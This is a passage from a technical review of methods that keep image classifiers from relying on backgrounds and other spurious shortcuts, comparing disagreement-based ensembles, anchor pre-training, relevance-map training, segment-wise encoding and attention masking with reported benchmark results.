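Heads can satisfy any of these losses without learning anything about the object. Suppose the first head classifies by the ground, the labelled huskies and lions come from one camera, and the unlabelled photographs come from another with a warmer colour balance. A second head could use the same rule on the first camera's images and reverse it on the second camera's. It would fit every label and disagree with the first head on every unlabelled image, but neither head would use the animal.

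Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling labelled from unlabelled images is easier than learning a second feature. They found that large networks learn such shortcuts more easily, which is one reason they sometimes reduced the weight of the disagreement loss to a millionth. Daniels and colleagues list the same problem as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. A reader of Armstrong's post noticed a similar loophole in comparing how classifiers rank images. A network could solve the task in any way and then reverse the ranking within each class.

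The best protection is to use unlabelled images that differ from the labelled ones only in how objects and backgrounds are combined. On the digit and vehicle images, D-BAT reached 73.3% accuracy when the unlabelled images showed new combinations of the same digits, cars and trucks, but only 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles. Ordinary training scored 50.0% in both cases. With medical images from several hospitals, even unlabelled images from a hospital other than the test hospital raised accuracy from 80.3% to 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for images from the test hospital itself.

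Altering the labelled photographs is not a substitute. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads to classify clean satellite images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones, so that their disagreement can be used to detect unfamiliar images. This suits that purpose, but blurring a photograph of a husky on snow leaves the husky on snow, so disagreement on the blurred copy can't teach a head to separate the animal from the snow.

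Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising differences between the representations of labelled and unlabelled images, so that the heads can't distinguish the two sets, but this could backfire. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) warns that aligning two sets of images often aligns spurious attributes such as the background, instead of the object. It also warns that a classifier that relies on the background can mislabel unlabelled images and then train on those labels. ACE faces this second risk because it treats its own most confident disagreements as correct. The 2026 paper instead minimises the worst loss over a range of plausible target distributions, which raised accuracy on its version of Waterbirds by 38.9 points over ordinary training.

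### Several shortcuts at once

Two heads may not be enough if an image contains two shortcuts. In UrbanCars, city cars mostly appear on city streets next to things like fire hydrants, so one head could rely on the street and the other on the hydrant. The heads would disagree as required, but neither would use the car.

More heads might solve this, but the evidence is mixed. On the collages of four pictures, going from two DivDis heads to four raised accuracy on the house-number picture from 66.5% to 75.1%, but Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two classifiers in their experiments. The collages have four equally predictive features by design, so extra heads have more features to learn. The number of disagreement patterns for ACE also grows quickly, as 2ᶠ − 2 for F heads, from two with two heads to 14 with four.

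A more basic problem is that removing one shortcut can strengthen another. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, introduced UrbanCars to measure this. They trained ResNet-50 networks with various repair methods and recorded how many points of accuracy each lost when the scene, the second object or both were unusual for the type of car. (Their figures for ordinary training differ somewhat from those in *ExMap*.)

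| Training method | Unusual scene | Unusual second object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| DFR, with labels for the scene only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Discarding images to balance scenes only | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
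| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Balancing the scenes removed the network's dependence on the scene but more than tripled the loss from an unusual second object, probably because the second object was now the only easy feature that still predicted the label.

The two rows for Just Train Twice show that a small change in settings can reverse which shortcut becomes stronger. After one *epoch* (one pass through the training set), the first network's predictions matched the scene in 82.6% of validation images and the second object in 60.6%, so its errors mostly identified cars in unusual scenes. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%, and the errors identified unusual second objects better than before. Someone who measured only one of the two shortcuts could judge either version a success.

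Li and colleagues found the same thing on ImageNet, including a shortcut that nobody had been looking for. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. In a separate experiment, refitting the last layer on images with replaced backgrounds shrank the background gap on ImageNet-9 from 5.2 to 4.7 points, but increased the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 to 36 points.

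*Last Layer Ensemble* addresses several shortcuts at once. Users must know which kinds of shortcut exist, but they don't need shortcut labels.

1. For each shortcut, choose an alteration that disrupts it, such as replacing the background, changing the texture or adding a watermark.
2. Fit one head on the unaltered images and one on each altered version, all on the same encoder.
3. Fit a further classifier that predicts which alteration, if any, an image has had.
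4. For a new image, add up the heads' scores, with more weight on the heads that match the predicted alteration.

Separate heads avoid conflicts between the alterations, such as when changing a photograph's texture makes a watermark stand out more. In a test on ImageNet, the watermark effect on cartons was 18 points with a single head trained on all the alterations and 10 with the ensemble. It was 36 when the heads were averaged without the classifier from step 3, so the improvement depended on choosing the right head for each image. However, the single head did better on one of the two texture tests.

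Unlike DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, Last Layer Ensemble makes its heads differ by training them on different images, and someone has to be able to edit each shortcut in the pixels. The final rule isn't strictly object-only, because the weights in step 4 can change with the background. If a new background looks like one of the edited ones, the predicted label could change while the car stays the same, so a paired swap test should include both edited and ordinary photographs.

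## Building encoders and readouts that separate the object

If the representation encodes the background, a head fitted on skewed images can use that background. One remedy is to retrain the encoder until changing the background hardly changes z. Another is to control which patches can influence the prediction. Most designs of both kinds need masks, but some need only a few dozen, and others generate their own.

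### Anchor pre-training

In May 2026, Zaazou and Thomas published background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP). It gives each object one target vector, its *anchor*, and trains the encoder to produce that vector whatever the background is.

1. Take 5,000 cut-out birds from CUB, leaving out every bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets.
2. Paste each bird onto K = 10 random scenes and run the composites through a frozen copy of CLIP or SigLIP 2. Average the ten vectors and scale the result to length 1. This is the bird's anchor, a.
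3. Take a second, trainable copy of the encoder. Paste each bird onto new random scenes and train the encoder to minimise 1 − cos(z, a), where z represents the new composite.
4. Freeze the encoder again and fit an ordinary linear probe on the skewed dataset.

If step 3 worked perfectly, each bird would have the same z on every background, so any head would be object-only, even one fitted to a completely correlated dataset. The anchors also stop the encoder from giving every image the same output, because different birds have different anchors. The entropy term had this role in the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues.

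The averaging in step 2 relies on the representation being roughly the sum of an object vector and a background vector. Write the vector of the k-th background as μ + εₖ, where μ is the average over all scenes. Before scaling, the anchor is then

v_object + μ + (ε₁ + … + ε_K)/K

The scenes are independent draws, so the products of different ε terms average to zero. If σ² is the mean squared length of one ε, the mean squared length of the last term is

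(1/K²) · Kσ² = σ²/K

Averaging over ten scenes therefore leaves a tenth of the background variance, which reduces the typical length of the background term to about a third. The term μ doesn't shrink, but it is the same for every bird, so it can't help tell them apart.

Zaazou and Thomas confirmed the 1/K decline, but they measured it on scenes without objects, where random sampling guarantees the decline for any encoder. A more informative result is that, as K grew, the anchors moved closer to text naming the object and further from text naming backgrounds. Removing the background doesn't require strict additivity, because the average representation of one bird over all backgrounds depends only on the bird. Additivity makes it more likely that this average still describes the bird well.

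A few scenes are enough in practice. Worst-group accuracy was 87.1% with one scene (K = 1), 90.9% with four and 92.1% with 16. One scene probably works so well because the encoder can't infer from a new composite which scene was used in the anchor, so it learns an average over similar birds.

### Results under complete correlation

To test whether the composites alone explain the benefit, Zaazou and Thomas trained a control encoder on the same composites with the same compute, but minimised cross-entropy on the class labels instead of the distance to an anchor. They then fitted a new linear probe on each frozen encoder. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

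| Encoder and dataset | Original encoder, 100% correlation | Control, 100% | BAP, 100% | BAP, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Waterbirds | 24.5% | 71.4% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| SigLIP 2, Waterbirds | 21.9% | 76.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| CLIP, gender | 5.3% | 64.6% | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| SigLIP 2, gender | 9.3% | 63.5% | 75.3% | 75.8% |

BAP's accuracy hardly depends on whether the correlation is complete, which we would expect if little background information is available to the probe. Training with cross-entropy on composites does not reward the first head for using the background, but it can leave background information in z, and a second head fitted on skewed images will learn to use it. Zaazou and Thomas measured how far the average representation moves when the same birds are switched from land to water backgrounds, relative to the spread within each set. The shift was 30.4 for the original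 CLIP encoder, 9.8 for the control and 2.2 after BAP.

BAP's lead over the control depends on the starting weights and is not always 20 points. With OpenAI's original CLIP weights, BAP reached 91.1% and the control 87.4%. With three other sets of CLIP weights, BAP stayed near 92%, while the control scored between 63.6% and 83.9%.

A user who needs only one classifier could keep the head trained on composites instead of fitting a new one on skewed images. AutoBackSwap does this and performed about as well as BAP on completely correlated Waterbirds, using an ordinary ResNet-50. BAP's main advantage is therefore that one encoder can serve several tasks, each with its own skewed dataset. Both methods create the missing groups by pasting waterbirds onto land, and the composites they used resemble the Waterbirds test images.

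### Random targets

Zaazou and Thomas also replaced the anchors with two random perpendicular vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, so mapping many backgrounds to one point is enough to remove the background on this dataset.

The same encoder failed badly on real photographs of similar species, with worst-group accuracy of 11.7% for bramblings and bulbuls and 7.1% for ptarmigans and prairie chickens. Zaazou and Thomas attribute this to an overly tight bottleneck and the loss of CLIP's semantic structure. Much of the failure may have a simpler cause. All four species are landbirds, and training had pushed all landbirds towards the same vector. This removed the difference between the two species in each pair, so the probe had to use whatever else predicted the label, including remnants of the background. Its average accuracy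 was only 23.1% and 14.7% on test sets that mostly swapped the two species' surroundings, so it was clearly relying on those surroundings.

Individual anchors avoid this problem because they preserve the differences between birds that CLIP represents, but they can't add differences that CLIP doesn't represent.

### Real photographs, rough masks and lost abilities

With proper anchors, the bird encoder did much better on the same CounterAnimal photographs. In the training set, each species appeared in only one kind of surroundings. BAP raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders for both pairs of species. When SigLIP 2 classified images by matching them to text, without a fitted head, it improved from 36.3% to 56.7% on bramblings and bulbuls.

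In a second test, Zaazou and Thomas pre-trained an encoder on about 80,000 cut-out vehicles, none of them trucks, and fitted a probe on photographs in which every car was on grass and every truck was on water. Worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than with the original CLIP encoder. The background invariance therefore extended to trucks, although pre-training had included the other class, cars.

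BAP works with rough masks. In a test with CLIP on completely correlated Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with accurate masks, 89.9% with masks enlarged by 15 pixels, 90.5% with masks shrunk by 21 pixels, and 82.5% with bounding boxes. Shrunken masks did much more harm in Roder and Schweighofer's method, which reuses the backgrounds of the same photographs, whereas BAP takes its backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes. BAP also needs few objects. With 50 birds, each pasted onto at least 16 scenes, it came within 3% of its result with about 5,000 birds.

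BAP makes the encoder far less general. Without a fitted head, the original CLIP recognised 81% of ocean scenes, 79% of rainforests and 93% of classrooms, but after BAP on birds it recognised only 1%, 5% and 0%. Recognition fell less for igloos (93% to 81%) and windmills (97% to 70%), perhaps because they are compact objects themselves. The encoder must also stay frozen after BAP, since fine-tuning it on skewed Waterbirds images sharply lowered worst-group accuracy again.

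### Training the relevance map

An earlier way to retrain an encoder with masks applies the loss to the encoder's heatmap instead of its output vector. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) fine-tuned vision transformers on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with masks. The heatmap assigns each pixel a relevance R from 0 to 1. The loss penalises R² on background pixels and, much more weakly, (1 − R)² on object pixels. A further term strengthens the network's existing prediction, because accuracy collapses without it.

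For ViT-B, accuracy rose from 16.0% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A and from 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 81.5% to 80.3%. Automatic masks worked nearly as well as human ones. The method discourages use of the background but does not prevent it. A heatmap is only an estimate of what the network uses, and training on it can improve the heatmap without fully changing the decision rule, so a good heatmap is no longer independent evidence of a good rule.

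*Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) changes the attention operation to allow negative values, so that a transformer can suppress irrelevant regions without an auxiliary model. It also introduces a metric for how well attention centres on the object, but this metric has the same weakness as a heatmap.

### Object evidence that the final vector loses

In some cases the encoder already separates the object from the background, but the readout loses that separation. In a standard vision transformer such as ViT-B/16, the classification head uses only the *class token*, an extra vector that gathers information from the 196 patch vectors through attention. Bersch and colleagues also applied the head to each patch vector to see which class it would predict from that vector alone.

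They did this for 75,000 of their composites, of which ViT-B/16 classified 57.2% correctly. They counted an error as found-but-lost if at least 20 patches predicted the correct class but the class token didn't. Such errors made up 14.1% of all composites, or about a third of the errors. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was among the class token's top five, and its median rank was 2. On average, about 54 patches predicted the correct class, compared with 142 in clearly correct cases. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the object's class while the class token moved away from it.

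Bersch and colleagues used these signs to build a re-ranking rule that replaces the class token's top-ranked class with its second-ranked class if three conditions hold.

- The two scores are close, with a difference below 1.0.
- The patches that predict the second choice form a tighter cluster. The *spread* of a class is the average distance of its patches from their centre, measured in patches in the second-to-last layer, and the first choice's spread must be larger by more than 1.0.
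- The two classes are not close relatives. Their distance on the ImageNet-OOC1k scale, which runs from 0 to 1, must exceed 0.5.

For example, nine patches in a solid square have a spread of 1.07, while four patches in the corners of the 14-by-14 grid have a spread of 9.2. If the first choice is "seashore" with the four corner patches and the second is "teapot" with the solid square, the rule switches to "teapot", as long as the other two conditions hold.

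The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others, but spoiled 456 correct predictions. The net gain is 4,249 of 75,000 images, or 5.7 percentage points. Bersch and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images, so this gain is in-sample. With the thresholds unchanged, four other transformers gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points. One of them averages its patch vectors instead of using a class token, so the problem isn't specific to class tokens. For the smallest model, ViT-S/16, the rule corrected fewer found-but-lost errors than the number of correct predictions it spoiled.

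Compactness is also a convenient clue in these composites because each contains a single pasted object. In a street photograph, a fire hydrant can form a tighter cluster than the car behind it, and the rule could then switch to the wrong class. Bersch and colleagues present the rule as a diagnostic test, not as a method for use. It also can't help with errors in which few patches predict the object, and these errors account for most of the fall in accuracy as backgrounds become less related.

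### Encoding each segment separately

OCCAM, the object-centric pipeline in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, encodes each image segment separately so that a classifier can use one segment and ignore the rest. It has four steps.

1. A segmenter or a slot model divides the image into masks.
2. For each mask, OCCAM greys out everything else, crops to the segment and enlarges it.
3. The encoder processes each crop separately.
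4. A score selects one crop as the object, and the classifier labels that crop.

When a slot model supplies the masks, OCCAM discards the slot vectors and applies the masks to the original image pixels. Discarding the vectors matters because the slot model computes them from features that may already mix object and background.

The result depends heavily on step 4. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for CLIP ViT-L/14. All rows except the first and last use masks from the segmenter HQES.

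| How the segment is chosen | Worst group |
|---|---|
| No segmentation, whole image | 83.6% |
| Highest confidence of one model | 78.6% |
| Lowest average entropy of five models | 86.8% |
| Highest probability of the true label | 96.0% |
| True mask of the bird | 96.7% |

Entropy, −Σ p log p, is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few classes. Choosing by entropy gains only 3.2 of the 13.1 points that the true mask would. On ImageNet-9 composites with random backgrounds, it lowers accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%.

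Confidence is probably a poor basis for choosing a segment, because CLIP had to assign one of 200 bird species to every segment, including pieces of lake. If it associates water with ducks, it may label a piece of lake as a duck with high confidence. Choosing segments by confidence would then reintroduce background reliance, even though each crop shows only one segment.

How the encoder receives the mask also matters. AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as a fourth image channel and leaves the background pixels in place, reached 89.1% accuracy in the worst group, while ordinary CLIP with the background greyed out reached 96.0%. Both figures use the true label to choose the segment. Without masks, AlphaCLIP's accuracy (79.8%) was already lower than ordinary CLIP's, but the result suggests that its encoder still uses the background.

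### Masking before or after the encoder

A mask can act before the encoder mixes the patches (early masking) or after (late masking). *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) compared the two in convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a classifier that finds its own masks.

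Late masking lets the background through, because attention has already mixed it into the object's patch vectors.

In a transformer, early masking prevents this by adding a term M to the attention scores in every layer:

attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M)

The matrix QKᵀ/√D scores how strongly each patch attends to every other patch. M is 0 where both patches are selected and −∞ elsewhere. Since e^(−∞) = 0, a selected patch gives no weight to the background in any layer.

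A soft mask can also leak, because it gives background patches small weights instead of zeros. Suppose 40 object patches have a weight of 0.95 each and 156 background patches have 0.05 each. The background then supplies 7.8 of a total weight of 45.8, or 17%.

To compare the designs, Aniraj and colleagues trained classifiers for 200 bird species on ordinary CUB photographs and tested them on the same species against misleading backgrounds. All the classifiers below use or build on DINOv2.

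| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Late masking, trained segmenter | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Early masking, trained segmenter | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Aniraj and colleagues' method, 8 parts | 90.4% | 86.2% |

Late masking did no better than a frozen encoder without a mask, while early masking gained 12 points. With the true masks on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 97.2% for early masking and 84.0% for late masking. Late masking therefore fails on misleading backgrounds, which the pooling study hardly tested.

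### Learning which patches to admit

Early masking needs a mask for every new image. Aniraj and colleagues' method, iFAM ("inherently faithful attention maps"), uses two transformers and learns to produce these masks with only class labels as supervision.

The first transformer takes the whole image as input and assigns each patch to one of several object parts or to the background. The parts are shared across classes, so one might cover heads and another wings. Besides the classification loss, other losses encourage distinct and consistent parts, and one of them is based on the assumption that the background is more likely to touch the edge of the image. The second transformer receives only the patches assigned to parts and makes the prediction.

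A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so training uses the standard method of computing the prediction with the hard mask and the gradient with a soft version of it. Training can then use the second transformer's errors to improve the first one's selection.

On Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation, iFAM reached 97.0% accuracy on the rarest training group. Fine-tuned DINOv2 already reached 95.8%, so most of that accuracy comes from the encoder. iFAM's design makes a bigger difference on MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog images where dogs are mostly outdoors in training and always indoors in the test. Removing one component at a time shows which ones matter on MetaShift and on the 200 species.

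| Version of iFAM, 4 parts | 200 species, misleading backgrounds | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Soft masks | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| One region, no part-shaping losses | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| First transformer only (late masking) | 76.0% | 75.5% |

Of the two leaks, masking too late does far more harm than masking softly. The third row shows a different failure. When the selector is trained only for classification, training favors any patch that helps predict the label, including background. The part-shaping losses add some of the information missing from skewed labels by making assumptions about how objects look and where they appear. These assumptions don't fit every dataset, and Aniraj and colleagues had to switch off the one about image edges for chest X-rays.

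The selector also limits iFAM's guarantee. The second transformer can't use an excluded patch directly, but the selector takes the whole image as input, so a new background can change which patches it selects. With eight parts, the selected regions overlapped the true bird by only 68.6% on the misleading backgrounds. If background and class were completely correlated, a selector could treat a patch of grass as part of every cow.

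Because the parts are visible, users can correct some of these errors. When the model used eight parts on MetaShift, one of them consistently covered indoor furnishings. Removing that part raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%, and also dropping patches that didn't resemble their part's usual examples raised it to 83.0%. Using four parts with no corrections gave 88.6%, so the number of parts is an important setting. On chest X-rays, the same two corrections raised the worst group's AUROC from 0.659 to 0.690 but lowered the average from 0.921 to 0.911.

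### What each design needs

| Design | Masks and labels | Computing | How the background can still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor pre-training | Cut-outs of about 50 objects or more; class labels only for the head | About 6 hours on one H100 for the vehicle encoder; predictions cost nothing extra | Scenes unlike those in pre-training |
| Relevance-map training | 1,500 masks, which can be automatic | Short fine-tuning on one GPU | The map may not reflect the decision |
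| Patch re-ranking | No masks; labelled images to set thresholds | No training; one pass per image | Both candidate classes come from the class token |
| Segment-by-segment classification (OCCAM) | A ready-made segmenter; no labels | No training; one pass per segment and model | The wrong segment |
| Region-restricted attention (iFAM) | Class labels only | About 3 hours on eight A100s for Waterbirds; predictions cost about 30% more | The selector may admit background |

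OCCAM uses the most compute per prediction. With ten segments and five models judging each one, a single photograph takes 50 encoder passes, plus running the segmenter. The 30% figure for iFAM assumes that objects cover about 30% of the image and that the software skips the excluded patches.

Anchor pre-training has the most direct support for a completely correlated dataset, because Zaazou and Thomas tested it on one. OCCAM can avoid the skewed labels by matching crops to text, so it is a reasonable choice when each photograph has one obvious object and nobody can supply cut-outs. iFAM learns its selection from the skewed labels, so users should inspect its masks on a few dozen images before relying on its accuracy.
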